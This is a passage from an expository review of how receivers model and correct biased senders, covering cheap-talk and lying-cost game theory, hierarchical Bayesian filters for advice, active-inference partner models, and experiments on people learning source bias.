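
The stake model fits about as well as a separate offset for each topic, and unlike those offsets, it lets the receiver predict the seller's bias on a new topic. If the seller also owns half of a café, its stake in the café's score is 0.5, so the receiver can expect it to overrate the café by about 1.5 points before checking any of its claims about the café.

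A change in the sender's stake can reveal its bias even without any checks. Suppose a product's quality stays at 5. The seller scores it 8 while selling it, 5 after dropping it, and 2 once a rival has taken it over. Only the bias changes, so the receiver can solve for both the bias and the quality. This works only if the seller is honest when it has no stake. If it also scored everything one point too high, the scores would be 9, 6 and 3, and the receiver would still find the right k but would put the quality at 6.

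### From a motive to a reporting rule

The stake equation assumes that bias is proportional to stake. A sender model, the part of the generative model that derives reports from what the sender knows and wants, can supply a reason. Suppose each extra point in the report earns the seller g times its stake, and a lie costs it more the further it strays from the truth, because of penalties, effort or conscience. The seller chooses the report y that maximises

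gsy − (c/2)(y − x)²

The sender's best choice is y = x + (g/c)s, where the penalty for one more point of exaggeration equals the reward. So k is g/c, the reward for exaggerating divided by the penalty. If a regulator doubled the penalty for lying, the receiver could expect the bias to fall from 3 to 1.5 without waiting for new checks, whereas a receiver using a learned offset would keep subtracting 3.

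Often the receiver doesn't know the sender's motive. It can treat the motive as a hidden type t, with a reporting rule for each type, and add up the possibilities:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) Σₜ p(t) p(y | x, t)

Suppose the receiver expects a product's quality to be 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and thinks the sender is equally likely to be honest or a promoter who adds 3 points. Both types' reports have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sender reports 8. The receiver expected a report of 5 from an honest sender and 8 from a promoter, so the probability that the sender is a promoter rises to 71%. The best estimate of the quality is 7.4 if the sender is honest and 5 if it is a promoter. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.7. The standard deviation of the quality is now 1.4, compared with 0.9 if the receiver knew the sender's type, because the receiver is also unsure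 whether to subtract the 3 points.

The report changed the receiver's belief about the sender only because the receiver already had an expectation about the product. The odds that the sender was a promoter rose from even to about 2.5 to one. A single checked claim with an error of 3 points would have raised them to 90 to one. A checked weather report would have left them even, since both types report the weather honestly. So even if a sender has a perfect record on topics where it has no stake, a receiver with this model wouldn't count that record as evidence of honesty about the sender's own product.

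### Advisers whose intentions change

A fixed type poorly describes a sender whose interests shift. An alternative is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which tracks a changing quantity and how fast it changes. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) applied a three-level version to advice in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*.

The lowest level is the accuracy of one piece of advice, which is either right or wrong. The middle level is the adviser's fidelity, f, its current tendency to give accurate advice. Fidelity can be any number, and the probability that the advice is right is

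1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of zero means the advice is no better than a coin toss, and a negative f means it is wrong more often than right. The receiver can therefore represent an adviser who misleads and do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The top level is the volatility of the adviser's intentions, z. After each piece of advice, f takes a random step with variance e^(κz + ω), where κ sets how strongly volatility affects the steps and ω sets their usual size. Volatility drifts in the same way.

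After each outcome, the receiver moves its estimate of f by the prediction error divided by the precision of its belief about f. Suppose it thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, with a variance of 0.4 in its belief about f, and the adviser is then wrong. The prediction error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If the receiver believes that intentions are stable, and expects steps with a variance of 0.1, it can treat the mistake as a slip, and its estimate of the adviser's accuracy falls to 73%. If it believes they are volatile, and expects steps with a variance of 2, it can treat the same mistake as a sign that the adviser's intentions have changed, and the estimate falls to 50%.

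The receiver learns volatility from how much it revises its view of the adviser. When the squared revision plus the remaining uncertainty is greater than the variance it predicted, its estimate of z goes up. In the stable case above, this sum is 20% more than predicted, so the receiver becomes a little readier to believe that the adviser has changed. If the advice had been right, the sum would have been 6% less than predicted.

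### Testing the filter with real advisers

Diaconescu and colleagues paired 32 male volunteers as players and advisers. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which gave one colour a 55, 65 or 75% chance. The adviser sat opposite, received a tip that was right 80% of the time, and held up a blue or green card. The player gained a point for a correct bet and lost a point for a wrong one.

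The payments gave the adviser a reason to switch between helping and hindering the player. The player earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one for finishing above 115. The adviser earned his larger bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. He therefore gained by helping the player up to 35 points and then holding him there, or by helping again if that failed. The players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but they did not know what the incentives were.

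Nine of the 16 advisers followed the incentives, switching between help and deception, and 74% of their recommendations were correct. Four aimed for the smaller bonus from the start because they thought it was fair to both sides, and 85% of their recommendations were correct. The other three, who were the only advisers to reach the larger bonus, tried to confuse the player throughout, and 56% of their recommendations were correct.

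The success of those three advisers fits what a learned likelihood matrix would predict. An adviser who always reversed his tip would have been wrong 80% of the time, and a player who noticed and did the opposite would have gained 0.19 nats of information from each recommendation. Advice that was wrong 56% of the time carried less than 0.01 nats. The players who faced these advisers seem to have noticed that the advice carried little information, because they gave it an average weight of only 0.19 and relied on the pie chart.

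To find out how the players learned, the researchers fitted 12 models to their bets. The best model had all three levels, combined the advice with the pie chart, and assumed that players bet less consistently when they thought the adviser's intentions were volatile. It had a more than 99% probability of being the most common model among such players. Simpler models, including one with a fixed learning rate and one with constant volatility, did much worse. The best model's estimates of the adviser's reliability also tracked the players' ratings of the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative.

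In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from six decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. The players could see which deck he used. They gave this advice less weight than advice given on purpose (0.28 against 0.39) and bet correctly less often (64% of rounds against 73%). Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice that someone gives on purpose. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence on whether inferring intentions helped, because a player who ignored the adviser and always bet on the likelier colour would have been right about 65% of the time, and one who followed every recommendation about 74%.

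Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, showed recordings of such advisers to 43 volunteers. The advice was helpful for 34 rounds, changeable for 102 and helpful again for 34. The best model was a version of the filter in which the estimated volatility drifts towards a resting level that differs from person to person. On average that level was higher than the starting estimate, so people tended to see the adviser as increasingly changeable, whatever the outcomes. Charlton and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell an adviser who changes his mind from one who is inconsistent when each outcome is only right or wrong.

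When people have no pie chart and must learn the odds from experience, they must also decide how much to trust what they have learned. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) found that the best model weighted advice and experience by the precision of the prediction each supported. The model also needed a separate term for how readily a person follows an adviser regardless of the evidence. In the study's simulations, an agent that ignored volatility earned 21.6 fewer points on average than one that tracked it.

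The filter infers how helpful an adviser is being but doesn't model why. In the 2014 experiment, the advisers' incentives changed when the player's score reached 35. The filter treats fidelity as drifting at random, so it can respond only after some bad advice. A receiver that knew the advisers' payments could have predicted the switch. The experiments also make the receiver's task easier because every piece of advice soon turns out to be right or wrong. If the receiver stopped seeing outcomes, the filter would have no prediction errors to learn from.

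### Talk that costs nothing

The filter also leaves out what the adviser thinks the player will do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when sender and receiver each anticipate the other. In its model, the sender knows the truth, the receiver must choose how to act, and their preferences differ. The sender can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

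Suppose the product's quality x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The receiver wants to act on x, while the sender wants it to act as if the quality were x + d. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants. Honest reporting can't last, because if the receiver believed the sender, the sender would add d. If the receiver then subtracted d, the sender would add more. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every stable outcome, the sender reports only a range that contains the true quality.

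With d = 1, the most informative outcome has two ranges, below 3 and above 3. A receiver who hears "low" acts on 1.5, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" acts on 6.5. A sender with a product of quality 3 wants the receiver to act on 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no preference between the two words. Senders with better products prefer "high" and those with worse products prefer "low", so none has a reason to lie. In general, each range must be 4d wider than the one below it, which limits how many ranges fit on the scale.

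| Gap between sender's and receiver's aims (d) | Most ranges possible | Standard deviation left after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.89 |

If the gap is 2.5 points or more, only one range fits, so the sender's words carry no information and the receiver is left with its prior. The last row applies to a seller who wants buyers to think its product is 3 points better than it is. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the outcome with the most ranges is best for both sides before the sender learns the quality, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, and the theorem still holds.

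A receiver that understands the sender's motives is therefore not misled on average, even when the sender has a motive to deceive it. In the example with two ranges, the receiver acts on 1.5 three times in ten and on 6.5 seven times in ten, which averages 5, the true mean. The conflict of interest limits precision by making the messages vague, but it leaves no systematic error to correct.

### Inflated reports and credulous receivers

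Real sellers do exaggerate, and some buyers believe them. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, explain this by adding receivers who take every report literally. A receiver that reads messages through an identity mapping is credulous in this sense. Suppose a share q of the audience believes the report y, and the rest work out the truth x. If the sender cares about the average response, it wants

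(1 − q)x + qy = x + d

which gives y = x + d/q. With d = 1 and a third of the audience credulous, the sender adds 3 points. The credulous third overestimate the quality by 3, the others subtract 3 and get it exactly right, and the average belief is 1 point too high, just as the sender wants. Unlike in cheap talk, the report reveals the exact quality to anyone who knows the rule.

The observed bias thus depends on the audience as well as on the sender. If half the credulous receivers learned to correct for the bias, the credulous share would fall from a third to a sixth, and the sender would add 6 points instead of 3, which would double the error of the remaining credulous receivers. A receiver that had learned an offset of 3 from past checks would then overestimate by 3 points, while a receiver that modelled the sender and knew the new share could predict the change.

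Lying costs have a similar effect even when nobody is credulous. Suppose the sender loses r(y − x)² by exaggerating, in addition to the square of its distance from what it wants, and quality has a minimum of 0 but no maximum. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues derive, the inflation v = y − x satisfies

−v − (d/r) ln(1 − vr/d) = x

The sender's exaggeration starts at zero for the worst product and climbs towards d/r. With d = 1 and r = 1/3, the sender adds 1.5 points when the quality is about 0.6 and 2.7 when it is 4.2, but never as much as 3. A receiver that subtracted a constant 3 would be nearly right about good products but would rate bad ones too low. A receiver that used the sender's rule to correct each report would recover every product's true quality, so the sender would incur the penalty for lying without deceiving anyone.

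These results depend on the scale having no upper limit. If scores stop at 10, a seller can't add 3 points to a product that deserves 9. Kartik and colleagues note that the sender then reveals the exact quality only up to some threshold below the maximum. Above that threshold, the sender can give the same report for different qualities, and the receiver can't tell them apart however well it models the sender.

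In pure cheap talk, a conflict of interest only makes messages less informative, so a financial firm should want to separate its analysts from its bankers. But when some investors are credulous, the firm can profit by misleading them and may prefer not to separate the two. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for regulators to require the separation.

### Choosing which truths to tell

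A sender can also mislead without saying anything false, by selecting what to report. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers of a good product write glowing reviews 40% of the time, mild praise 40% and complaints 20%. For a bad product the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. Taken at face value, one piece of mild praise raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 57%.

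Now suppose the seller has five reviews and shows the best. If the best is only mild praise, none of the five was glowing. That would happen 7.7% of the time with a good product and 51% of the time with a bad one, so the probability that the product is good falls to 13%. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument in favour of something can count against it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins attribute it to listeners reasoning about how a persuader chooses evidence.

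The effect depends on what the receiver believes about the sender. Mild praise still counts in the product's favour if someone picked the review at random. With the numbers above, it counts against the product once the receiver thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that the seller chose the best review. Selection also weakens a glowing review, which raises the probability of a good product to 80% if someone picked it at random, but to only 69% if it is the best of five.

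Checking that the review is authentic wouldn't expose this seller, because the customer did write it. The bias comes from which review the seller chose to show, so the receiver needs to know how many reviews there were, or at least ask what a seller with a good product would have shown.

Oey, Schachner and Vul apply similar reasoning to outright lies. Liars have a reason to be moderate. Suppose sellers state how many of their last ten customers were satisfied, half of all customers are satisfied on average, and one seller in ten lies. If liars always claimed ten, a receiver who heard "ten" could be 99% sure it was a lie, since honest sellers would almost never have that result. If liars always claimed seven, a receiver who heard "seven" could be only 49% sure. The best lie therefore depends on what the sender thinks the receiver expects, and the receiver's suspicion should depend on which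 lies it thinks a sender would choose.

### What active-inference agents infer about their partners

Active-inference researchers have modelled how agents infer others' motives for over a decade, mostly in games where the players act but do not make claims. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014) simulates an agent that repeatedly invests money with a partner who is either prosocial or antisocial. The partner's type is a hidden state that makes cooperation more or less likely. The agent's belief about the type after each round becomes its prior for the next, and the agent takes about ten rounds to become confident that its partner is antisocial.

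In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025), each agent has a separate belief about every other player's inclination to cooperate. The agents assume that others always play the move they intend, so they interpret accidental moves as deliberate.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) drops that assumption. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, and random errors flip some of their moves. The agent treats its partner's intention as the hidden state and the move as a noisy observation of it. If the agent is 95% sure before the move that its partner means to cooperate, and errors flip 10% of moves, there is a 68% probability that a single defection is an accident. If it is only 85% sure, the probability is 39%.

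Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, this agent cooperated more successfully than one that took moves at face value, but the two did about equally well once a quarter of all moves went wrong. With 5% errors, two of these agents playing each other did better than two of the simpler agents. Between 10% and 15% errors, however, their cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds. The agents could still tell accidents from hostility, but each correctly recognised the other's retaliation and retaliated in turn, so hostility became common. Mahadew and Shock gave their agent the true error rate, which the simpler agent didn't have, and this may explain part of its advantage.

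*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that infers its partner's general tendency to cooperate, how far the partner returns cooperation, how consistently it acts and its level of concern for the other player's payoff. The agent's own concern for its partner is a fixed number, and inferring a partner's motives is of little use to an agent that can't change how it responds. Better prediction did not produce cooperation between agents with no concern for their partners, and it did not protect agents that had such concern. An agent with a concern of 0.6 went on cooperating with one that had none, and earned 5 points less per round.

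None of these four models covers false reports. The agents observe moves, which may be hostile or accidental but can't be true or false. The filter for advice handles misleading statements, but it learns from outcomes and doesn't model the adviser's goals. A receiver for reports would need to combine the two approaches, with a likelihood matrix that depends on both the sender's intention and the state of the world.

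Such a receiver could use a partner's actions to interpret its reports. Suppose a helpful partner reports correctly 90% of the time whether a room is hot or cold, and a hostile one does so 10% of the time. A receiver that is 80% sure its partner is helpful would expect a report to be right with probability 0.74. If the partner's actions in another interaction lowered that confidence to 30%, the probability would fall to 0.34, and the receiver would think the opposite of the report more likely. The receiver could make this correction without checking any of the partner's reports, but it would have to assume that the partner has the same attitude in both settings.

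### When the sender model is wrong

Assuming the wrong motive for the sender can leave a receiver with a larger error than assuming none. Suppose the seller secretly owns the rival firm and overrates the rival's product by 3 points as well. A receiver that expects the seller to underrate that product by 3 points will add 3 to a score that is already 3 too high, making its estimate 6 points too high. Subtracting a predicted bias reduces the error only if the prediction has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. The receiver can limit this error by treating the coefficient and the stakes as uncertain and revising them after checks.

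The receiver should also limit the motives it considers. If any motive is possible, it can explain away any report and keep its earlier belief, as it can with a very vague prior on the bias. For example, a sender who says a product is good may want a sale, and one who says it is bad may want to seem candid.

The receiver also has to decide how many steps of mutual reasoning to assume. Take a seller who wants the buyer to overestimate its product by 3 points. If it expects the buyer to believe it, it adds 3. If it expects the buyer to subtract 3, it adds 6. A buyer who prepares for the second seller but meets the first subtracts 6 from a report that is 3 too high, and underestimates the product by 3. In theory, the escalation can stop if lying has a downside for the seller or if some buyers are credulous, but real people may stop much earlier. Diaconescu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by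 Xiang and colleagues of 195 investors in a trust game, about half of whom seemed not to simulate their partner's thinking, while the rest went one or two steps. The receiver can avoid guessing the number of steps by checking past claims, which show how much the seller has been adding, whatever its reasoning, but not how much it will add once that reasoning changes.

A receiver that suspects bias also discounts honest reports. In the earlier example with two types, a truthful report of 8 led to an estimate of 5.7, compared with 7.4 if the receiver had known the sender was honest. This extra discount reflects the sender's position rather than its conduct, and it can push honest senders to exaggerate. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that when receivers correct for inflation, they mistake a sender who tells the plain truth for one with something worse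 to report. For example, if all other sellers add 3 points, buyers will read an honest 5 as a 2.

Evidence about the individual sender can remove most of this penalty. If the receiver checks one claim that the sender had a reason to inflate and finds no error, the odds that the sender is honest rise from 1:1 to 90:1. When the sender next reports 8, the receiver estimates 7.3, almost as high as if it had known the sender was honest. Checking an accurate weather report instead would have left the estimate at 5.7, because the sender had no reason to inflate it.

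## How well people learn and correct a source's bias

A receiver that has learned a source's bias should subtract it from the source's reports, while one that treats the bias as noise only gives the reports less weight. Researchers can tell which people do by giving them sources whose bias and noise only the researchers know.

### Four news stations

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked people to imagine an alien planet with two policies, blue and green. On each trial, either policy was equally likely to be the better one. Participants saw how many of five experts at a news station endorsed blue, then judged which policy was better on a slider that ran from certainty in green to certainty in blue. The researchers told participants that stations might be biased, or more or less informative, but didn't describe the four stations they would see.

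Each expert chose independently, with probabilities that depended on the station and on which policy was better. The last three columns of the table show what a receiver who knew these probabilities should conclude.

| Station | Expert endorses blue when blue is better | Expert endorses blue when green is better | Chance that blue is better if three of five endorse it | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
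| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% | −2.2 | 0 |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% | 2.2 | −2.6 |

The slope and intercept describe how a participant responds to a station. Let k be the number of blue endorsements. The logarithm of the odds that blue is better is then

intercept + slope × (k − 2.5)

The slope is the weight the participant gives each endorsement, and it is negative if the participant inverts the station's advice. The intercept is a constant correction for slant. For example, three blue endorsements out of five are fewer than usual for the blue-biased station, so they are evidence for green.

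The ideal slope is the same for the blue-biased station as for the helpful one, and only the intercept differs. A receiver that tracked only how often a station's experts were right would estimate the blue-biased station's accuracy at 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. It would then treat the bias as noise, lowering the slope to 1.7 and leaving the intercept at zero. This amounts to following the station's majority, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. A receiver that allowed for the bias, and chose blue only after four or five blue endorsements, would be right 87% of the time, close to the 90% possible with the helpful station.

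### Learning when the truth is revealed

In the first experiment, 123 American adults spent 28 trials with each station and learned after every trial which policy had been better. They then answered six more questions without feedback, one for each possible number of blue endorsements. Schulz and colleagues used these answers to estimate a slope and an intercept for each participant and station.

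On average, participants inverted the opposite station's reports. They did no better than chance with this station in the first seven trials, but by the last seven they were almost as accurate as with the helpful station. They gave the random station a small weight, although the correct weight was zero.

Participants only partly learned the slant. Their average intercept for the blue-biased station was below zero, as it should have been, and there was no such shift for the other three stations. But when three of the biased station's five experts endorsed blue, participants were on average almost undecided, whereas a full correction would have made them 81% sure of green. Participants also differed widely. Most had intercepts for this station within the range seen for the unbiased stations, so a minority seems to have produced much of the average shift.

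The average slope was lower for the blue-biased station than for the helpful one, although the two should have been equal. Some participants may have treated part of the slant as noise. Other failures of learning could also have lowered the slope, and the study didn't distinguish between these explanations.

Participants had enough data to find the slant. Each policy was better in about 14 of the 28 trials, so they saw about 70 endorsements for each. A rate of 50% estimated from 70 endorsements has a standard error of six percentage points, so it is easy to distinguish from 90%. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the slant was harder to learn because describing it takes two probabilities, while describing each of the other stations takes one.

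### Learning from noisy feedback

A second experiment, with 111 other participants, replaced the truth with another panel of five experts, the Independent Council. Each council member was right 75% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions. The council's majority was right about 90% of the time, so it was a reference of the kind discussed earlier, a record with a known error rate.

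Participants learned less from it. With the opposite station, they did worse than chance in the first half of the trials and reached chance in the second. In the final questions, they inverted its advice on average, but only weakly. They still followed the random station to some extent. For the blue-biased station, the average intercept was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.70), so there was no detectable correction for the slant, though some individuals may have noticed it.

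Most participants didn't identify the council's slant, although the feedback they saw, even with its errors, was enough to reveal it. When Schulz and colleagues ran an ideal Bayesian learner with no initial expectations on the same task, it was almost as accurate with the council's feedback as with the truth.

### The fitted model and its trusting prior

For each station, the Bayesian model in this study learns how often the experts are right when blue is better and how often they are right when green is better. If the truth is revealed, it learns these two rates by counting, as with the free likelihood matrix described earlier. If the feedback is noisy, it weights both possible states by their probabilities and updates its beliefs about the two rates together.

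Schulz and colleagues fitted the model to each participant's behaviour using nine adjustable parameters, including ones for initial expectations and forgetting. The fitted model reproduced participants' slopes closely, with a correlation of 0.92 in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. For intercepts, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.17. The model therefore accounts well for how people learned to follow, ignore or invert a station, but poorly for who noticed a slant.

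The fit also showed that participants started out trusting. On average, they initially estimated that an expert was right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second, whereas a person with no expectations would assume 50%. This would explain why they were slow to ignore the random station and to invert the opposite one. Schulz and colleagues consider such a prior reasonable outside the laboratory, since most of the information people encounter is true. They suggest that participants relied on this prior more in the second experiment because learning was harder.

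In the first experiment, participants learned about helpful and unhelpful behaviour at about the same speed, so there was no sign of the common claim that trust is hard to build and easy to lose.

After each station, participants rated how much they trusted it and how much it had improved their decisions. They trusted the opposite station least, but rated it more useful than trustworthy, and about as useful as the random station. Some of them evidently saw that a consistently wrong source can be helpful. They trusted the blue-biased station less than the helpful one but more than the random one.

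### Knowing that a source is wrong is not enough

A weak inversion could mean that people haven't learned how often a source is wrong, or that they know but don't fully use that knowledge. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, removed the need to learn by labelling each source with the probability that it was right. In five experiments with 140 participants in total, people saw six sources predict red or blue and then chose a colour.

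Participants gave a source labelled 35% much less weight than one labelled 65%, although the two are equally informative. In the first set of experiments, one more prediction from a 65% source raised the log odds of choosing the colour it predicted by 1.40 in one group, while one more from a 35% source lowered them by only 0.63 in another group. Predictions from sources labelled 50% also swayed choices in every experiment, although they carried no information. Part of the incomplete inversion in the news-station task may therefore occur because people find it hard to reverse a message, even when they know they should.

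### Art agencies that estimate too high or too low

The news stations' slant changed how often experts endorsed each colour. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran studied a simpler bias, a constant dollar amount, in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, later retitled *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*.

In their task, 200 people managed an imaginary art gallery. On each trial they chose one of two paintings to sell, and an art agency estimated the price. The paintings' average prices ranged from $17 to $29, and individual sale prices varied around these averages with a standard deviation of $1. Favourable agencies estimated $3 too high on average, unfavourable ones $3 too low, and neutral ones were right on average. The noise in every agency's estimates had a standard deviation of $3. In the report equation, b was therefore +3, −3 or 0, and σ was 3.

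Participants met 12 agencies, two at a time. In the first phase with each pair, they saw the true price as well as the estimate, so they could check 12 estimates per agency. In the second phase, which was twice as long and used new paintings, they saw only the estimates. Their bonus depended on the true prices, and the instructions warned them that some agencies might estimate too high or too low.

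Vidal-Perez and colleagues inferred from participants' choices in the second phase that they corrected for the agencies' bias, but not by enough. People tend to choose a painting again after a good price, so repeat choices indicate how good participants took the price to be. When two agencies gave the same figure, participants were more likely to repeat the choice if the figure came from the unfavourable agency, which shows that they were correcting for bias. But overall they still repeated choices more often after estimates from a favourable agency than after estimates from an unfavourable one, whereas full correction would have removed this difference.

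To measure the corrections, the researchers fitted a learning rule in which the participant's estimate Q of a painting's value changes after each report F by

α(F − c − Q)

Here c is the correction for the agency and α is the learning rate, which has the same role as K in the earlier update rule. Relative to neutral agencies, participants subtracted $1.90 from favourable estimates and added $0.95 to unfavourable ones, when the right amount was $3 for both. Both corrections were significantly too small, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

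The fitted learning rates did not differ detectably between agencies, which is evidence against the idea that people treat bias as noise. A receiver that did so would take a biased agency's error variance to be 18 instead of 9. If it knew how much the paintings varied, its learning rate for the first estimate of a new painting would be about 0.49, compared with 0.64 for a neutral agency. The rates may still have differed by too little to detect, but participants corrected for the bias, so they did more than give biased agencies less weight.

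### Why people might correct too little

A Bayesian receiver would also correct by less than $3, because its prior pulls the estimated bias towards zero. Vidal-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have begun by assuming that agencies were neutral, and that the first phase may have been too short to overcome this assumption.

How much caution about small samples reduces a correction depends on the receiver's prior. Two thirds of the agencies were biased by $3, so the biases had a standard deviation of about $2.45. A receiver with a prior of that width would correct by about $2.67 after 12 checked claims. Participants' two corrections averaged about $1.43, which would require a prior standard deviation of only about $0.80. Under that prior, a $3 bias would be extremely unlikely, yet participants met several agencies with that bias. Caution about small samples therefore seems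 unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

Confusion about which agency was which could also shrink the average correction. The 188 participants asked to classify the agencies got about 70% of the biased ones right, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants who told the agencies apart better also corrected more, though the correlation was modest (0.29). But participants still corrected too little when the researchers grouped the agencies by participants' beliefs about them instead of by their true bias.

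Participants may also have had little reason to correct fully for bias. They only had to choose the better of two paintings, and each agency reported on all the paintings, so its bias raised or lowered all its assessments alike. A constant bias largely cancels out of a comparison, as with sender A's reports on two rooms. It would matter more if different agencies assessed different paintings, or if participants had to state a price.

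### How a neutral source comes to look biased

Participants also misjudged the neutral agencies. After the second phase, they tended to say a neutral agency's estimates were too low if the other agency in the pair was favourable, and too high if the other was unfavourable. This contrast effect was not detectable after the first phase, when they had just seen the true prices.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose that this happens because participants correct too little. Suppose a favourable and a neutral agency report equally often on the same paintings. A participant subtracts $1.90 from the favourable agency's estimates, which leaves them $1.10 too high, and subtracts nothing from the neutral agency's. On average, the participant then values the paintings $0.55 too high. Compared with those values, the neutral agency's estimates seem $0.55 too low and the favourable agency's corrected estimates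 $0.55 too high.

If the participant revises both agencies' estimated biases at the same rate to remove these errors, the estimates settle at +$2.45 and −$0.55. They now differ by the correct amount, $3, so the participant can't detect any remaining error from the reports. But the participant still overvalues the paintings by $0.55 and now believes that the honest agency underestimates them. This is the earlier problem of two senders without a reference, and it allows an initial error in one estimated bias to spread to the other.

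Simulations in *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs* showed that this process could produce the effect. The abstract emphasizes this "dual-learning" process, in which people update their beliefs about the sources and the paintings' values together. Participants might also have judged each agency relative to the other, or assumed that the two were opposites. The researchers suggest that mixing trials with known prices into the second phase might help people classify the agencies correctly.

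### What it cost to learn about the agencies

Participants' choices were 6.5 percentage points less accurate in the first phase, when they could see the true prices, than in the second, when they could not. This gap did not close as they gained experience. The fitted learning rate for the paintings' values was also 0.26 lower in the first phase, although it rose as the phase went on.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues conclude that participants prioritized learning about the agencies over learning about the paintings. In a simulation, they compared this strategy with ignoring the agencies' biases and learning about the paintings at the second-phase rate throughout. Learning the biases reduced first-phase accuracy by 7.8 points and raised second-phase accuracy by only 0.6 points.

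The priority is inferred from the fitted learning rates. In the first phase, participants saw two figures per trial instead of one, and the extra figure may have distracted them whether or not they were trying to learn the biases. The retitled version's abstract no longer mentions the loss of performance. The loss also depends on this task, where correcting the bias brought little benefit. A receiver that needed to know actual prices might benefit enough from the correction to accept the loss.

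### When sources differ in noise instead of bias

The same team studied noise separately in *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026). Participants chose between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They didn't see whether they had won, but were told by one of three computer agents. The instructions said that one agent always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one 50%. The lies came at random and reversed the true outcome.

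These agents differed in credibility but had no slant. An agent that lies half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, and one that tells the truth 75% of the time is equivalent to one that tells the truth half the time and guesses the rest of the time. The right response to both is to learn less from them, and the 204 participants in the main study did. The effect of an agent's feedback on the log odds of repeating a choice was 1.41 for the fully truthful agent, 0.49 for the 75% agent and 0.25 for the 50% agent.

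The last figure should have been zero. In an earlier study with 104 people, the researchers found no evidence of learning from the 50% agent. They suggest that random feedback was harder to ignore in the main study because participants had to keep track of three pairs of machines instead of one. Participants in the main study also learned more from the truthful agent just after hearing from a less credible one about the same machines. In both this task and the gallery, the neighbouring source affected how people used an accurate one.

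Together with the gallery experiment, these results suggest that people can respond differently to noise and bias. They learned less from noisier agents, but gave biased agencies about the same weight as neutral ones and shifted their estimates. The comparison is limited because the experiments used different people and tasks, and only the gallery participants had to learn for themselves what their sources were like.

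The claim that learners treat bias as noise is therefore too general when applied to people. It also misdescribes their most serious failure, which occurred when the news station was slanted and the feedback was noisy. Participants in that condition showed no detectable correction for the slant and gave the station's endorsements about as much weight as participants in the first experiment had, so they were closer to taking the station at face value than to discounting it.

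### What the artificial tasks leave out

None of these sources had a motive. The news stations were abstract symbols, and the instructions for the gallery task explained that an agency might estimate too high because it usually dealt in expensive art. The agents in the slot-machine task lied at random and gained nothing by it. This design let the researchers measure learning without interference from participants' opinions about real sources. It also removed the clue that a receiver with a sender model would use, since participants couldn't predict an agency's bias from what it stood to earn. The earlier advice-taking experiments had advisers with motives, but the filter fitted to them tracks only how often advice is right, so it can't distinguish a bias towards one colour from noise.

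People's motives could also make them worse at correcting for bias. They may accept flattering reports too readily, or dismiss a source because it belongs to the other political side. In the news-station experiments, participants' answers to questionnaires on general trust and media habits didn't predict their performance. Schulz and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning, which their task excluded, may explain more of people's attitudes to real news.

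The biases were also unusually simple, since each source kept the same bias throughout and none reacted to being corrected. Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on the harm that biased information does. That seems plausible for biases that vary by topic or are tied to a person's identity. It is less certain where mistakes have serious consequences, because the task hardly rewarded accurate correction and people might try harder if it did. An experiment could test both possibilities by paying the agencies a commission on only some paintings and paying participants for stating the right price.

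## Choosing which claims to check

Checking ten claims reveals most of sender A's three-degree bias, but each check requires the receiver to ask A a question, find out the true answer some other way, and delay its other work. In the art-gallery experiment, people made worse choices while they were learning about the agencies. A receiver therefore needs a rule for which claims to check and when to stop. Active inference offers a starting point, because its agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain, which researchers call epistemic foraging.

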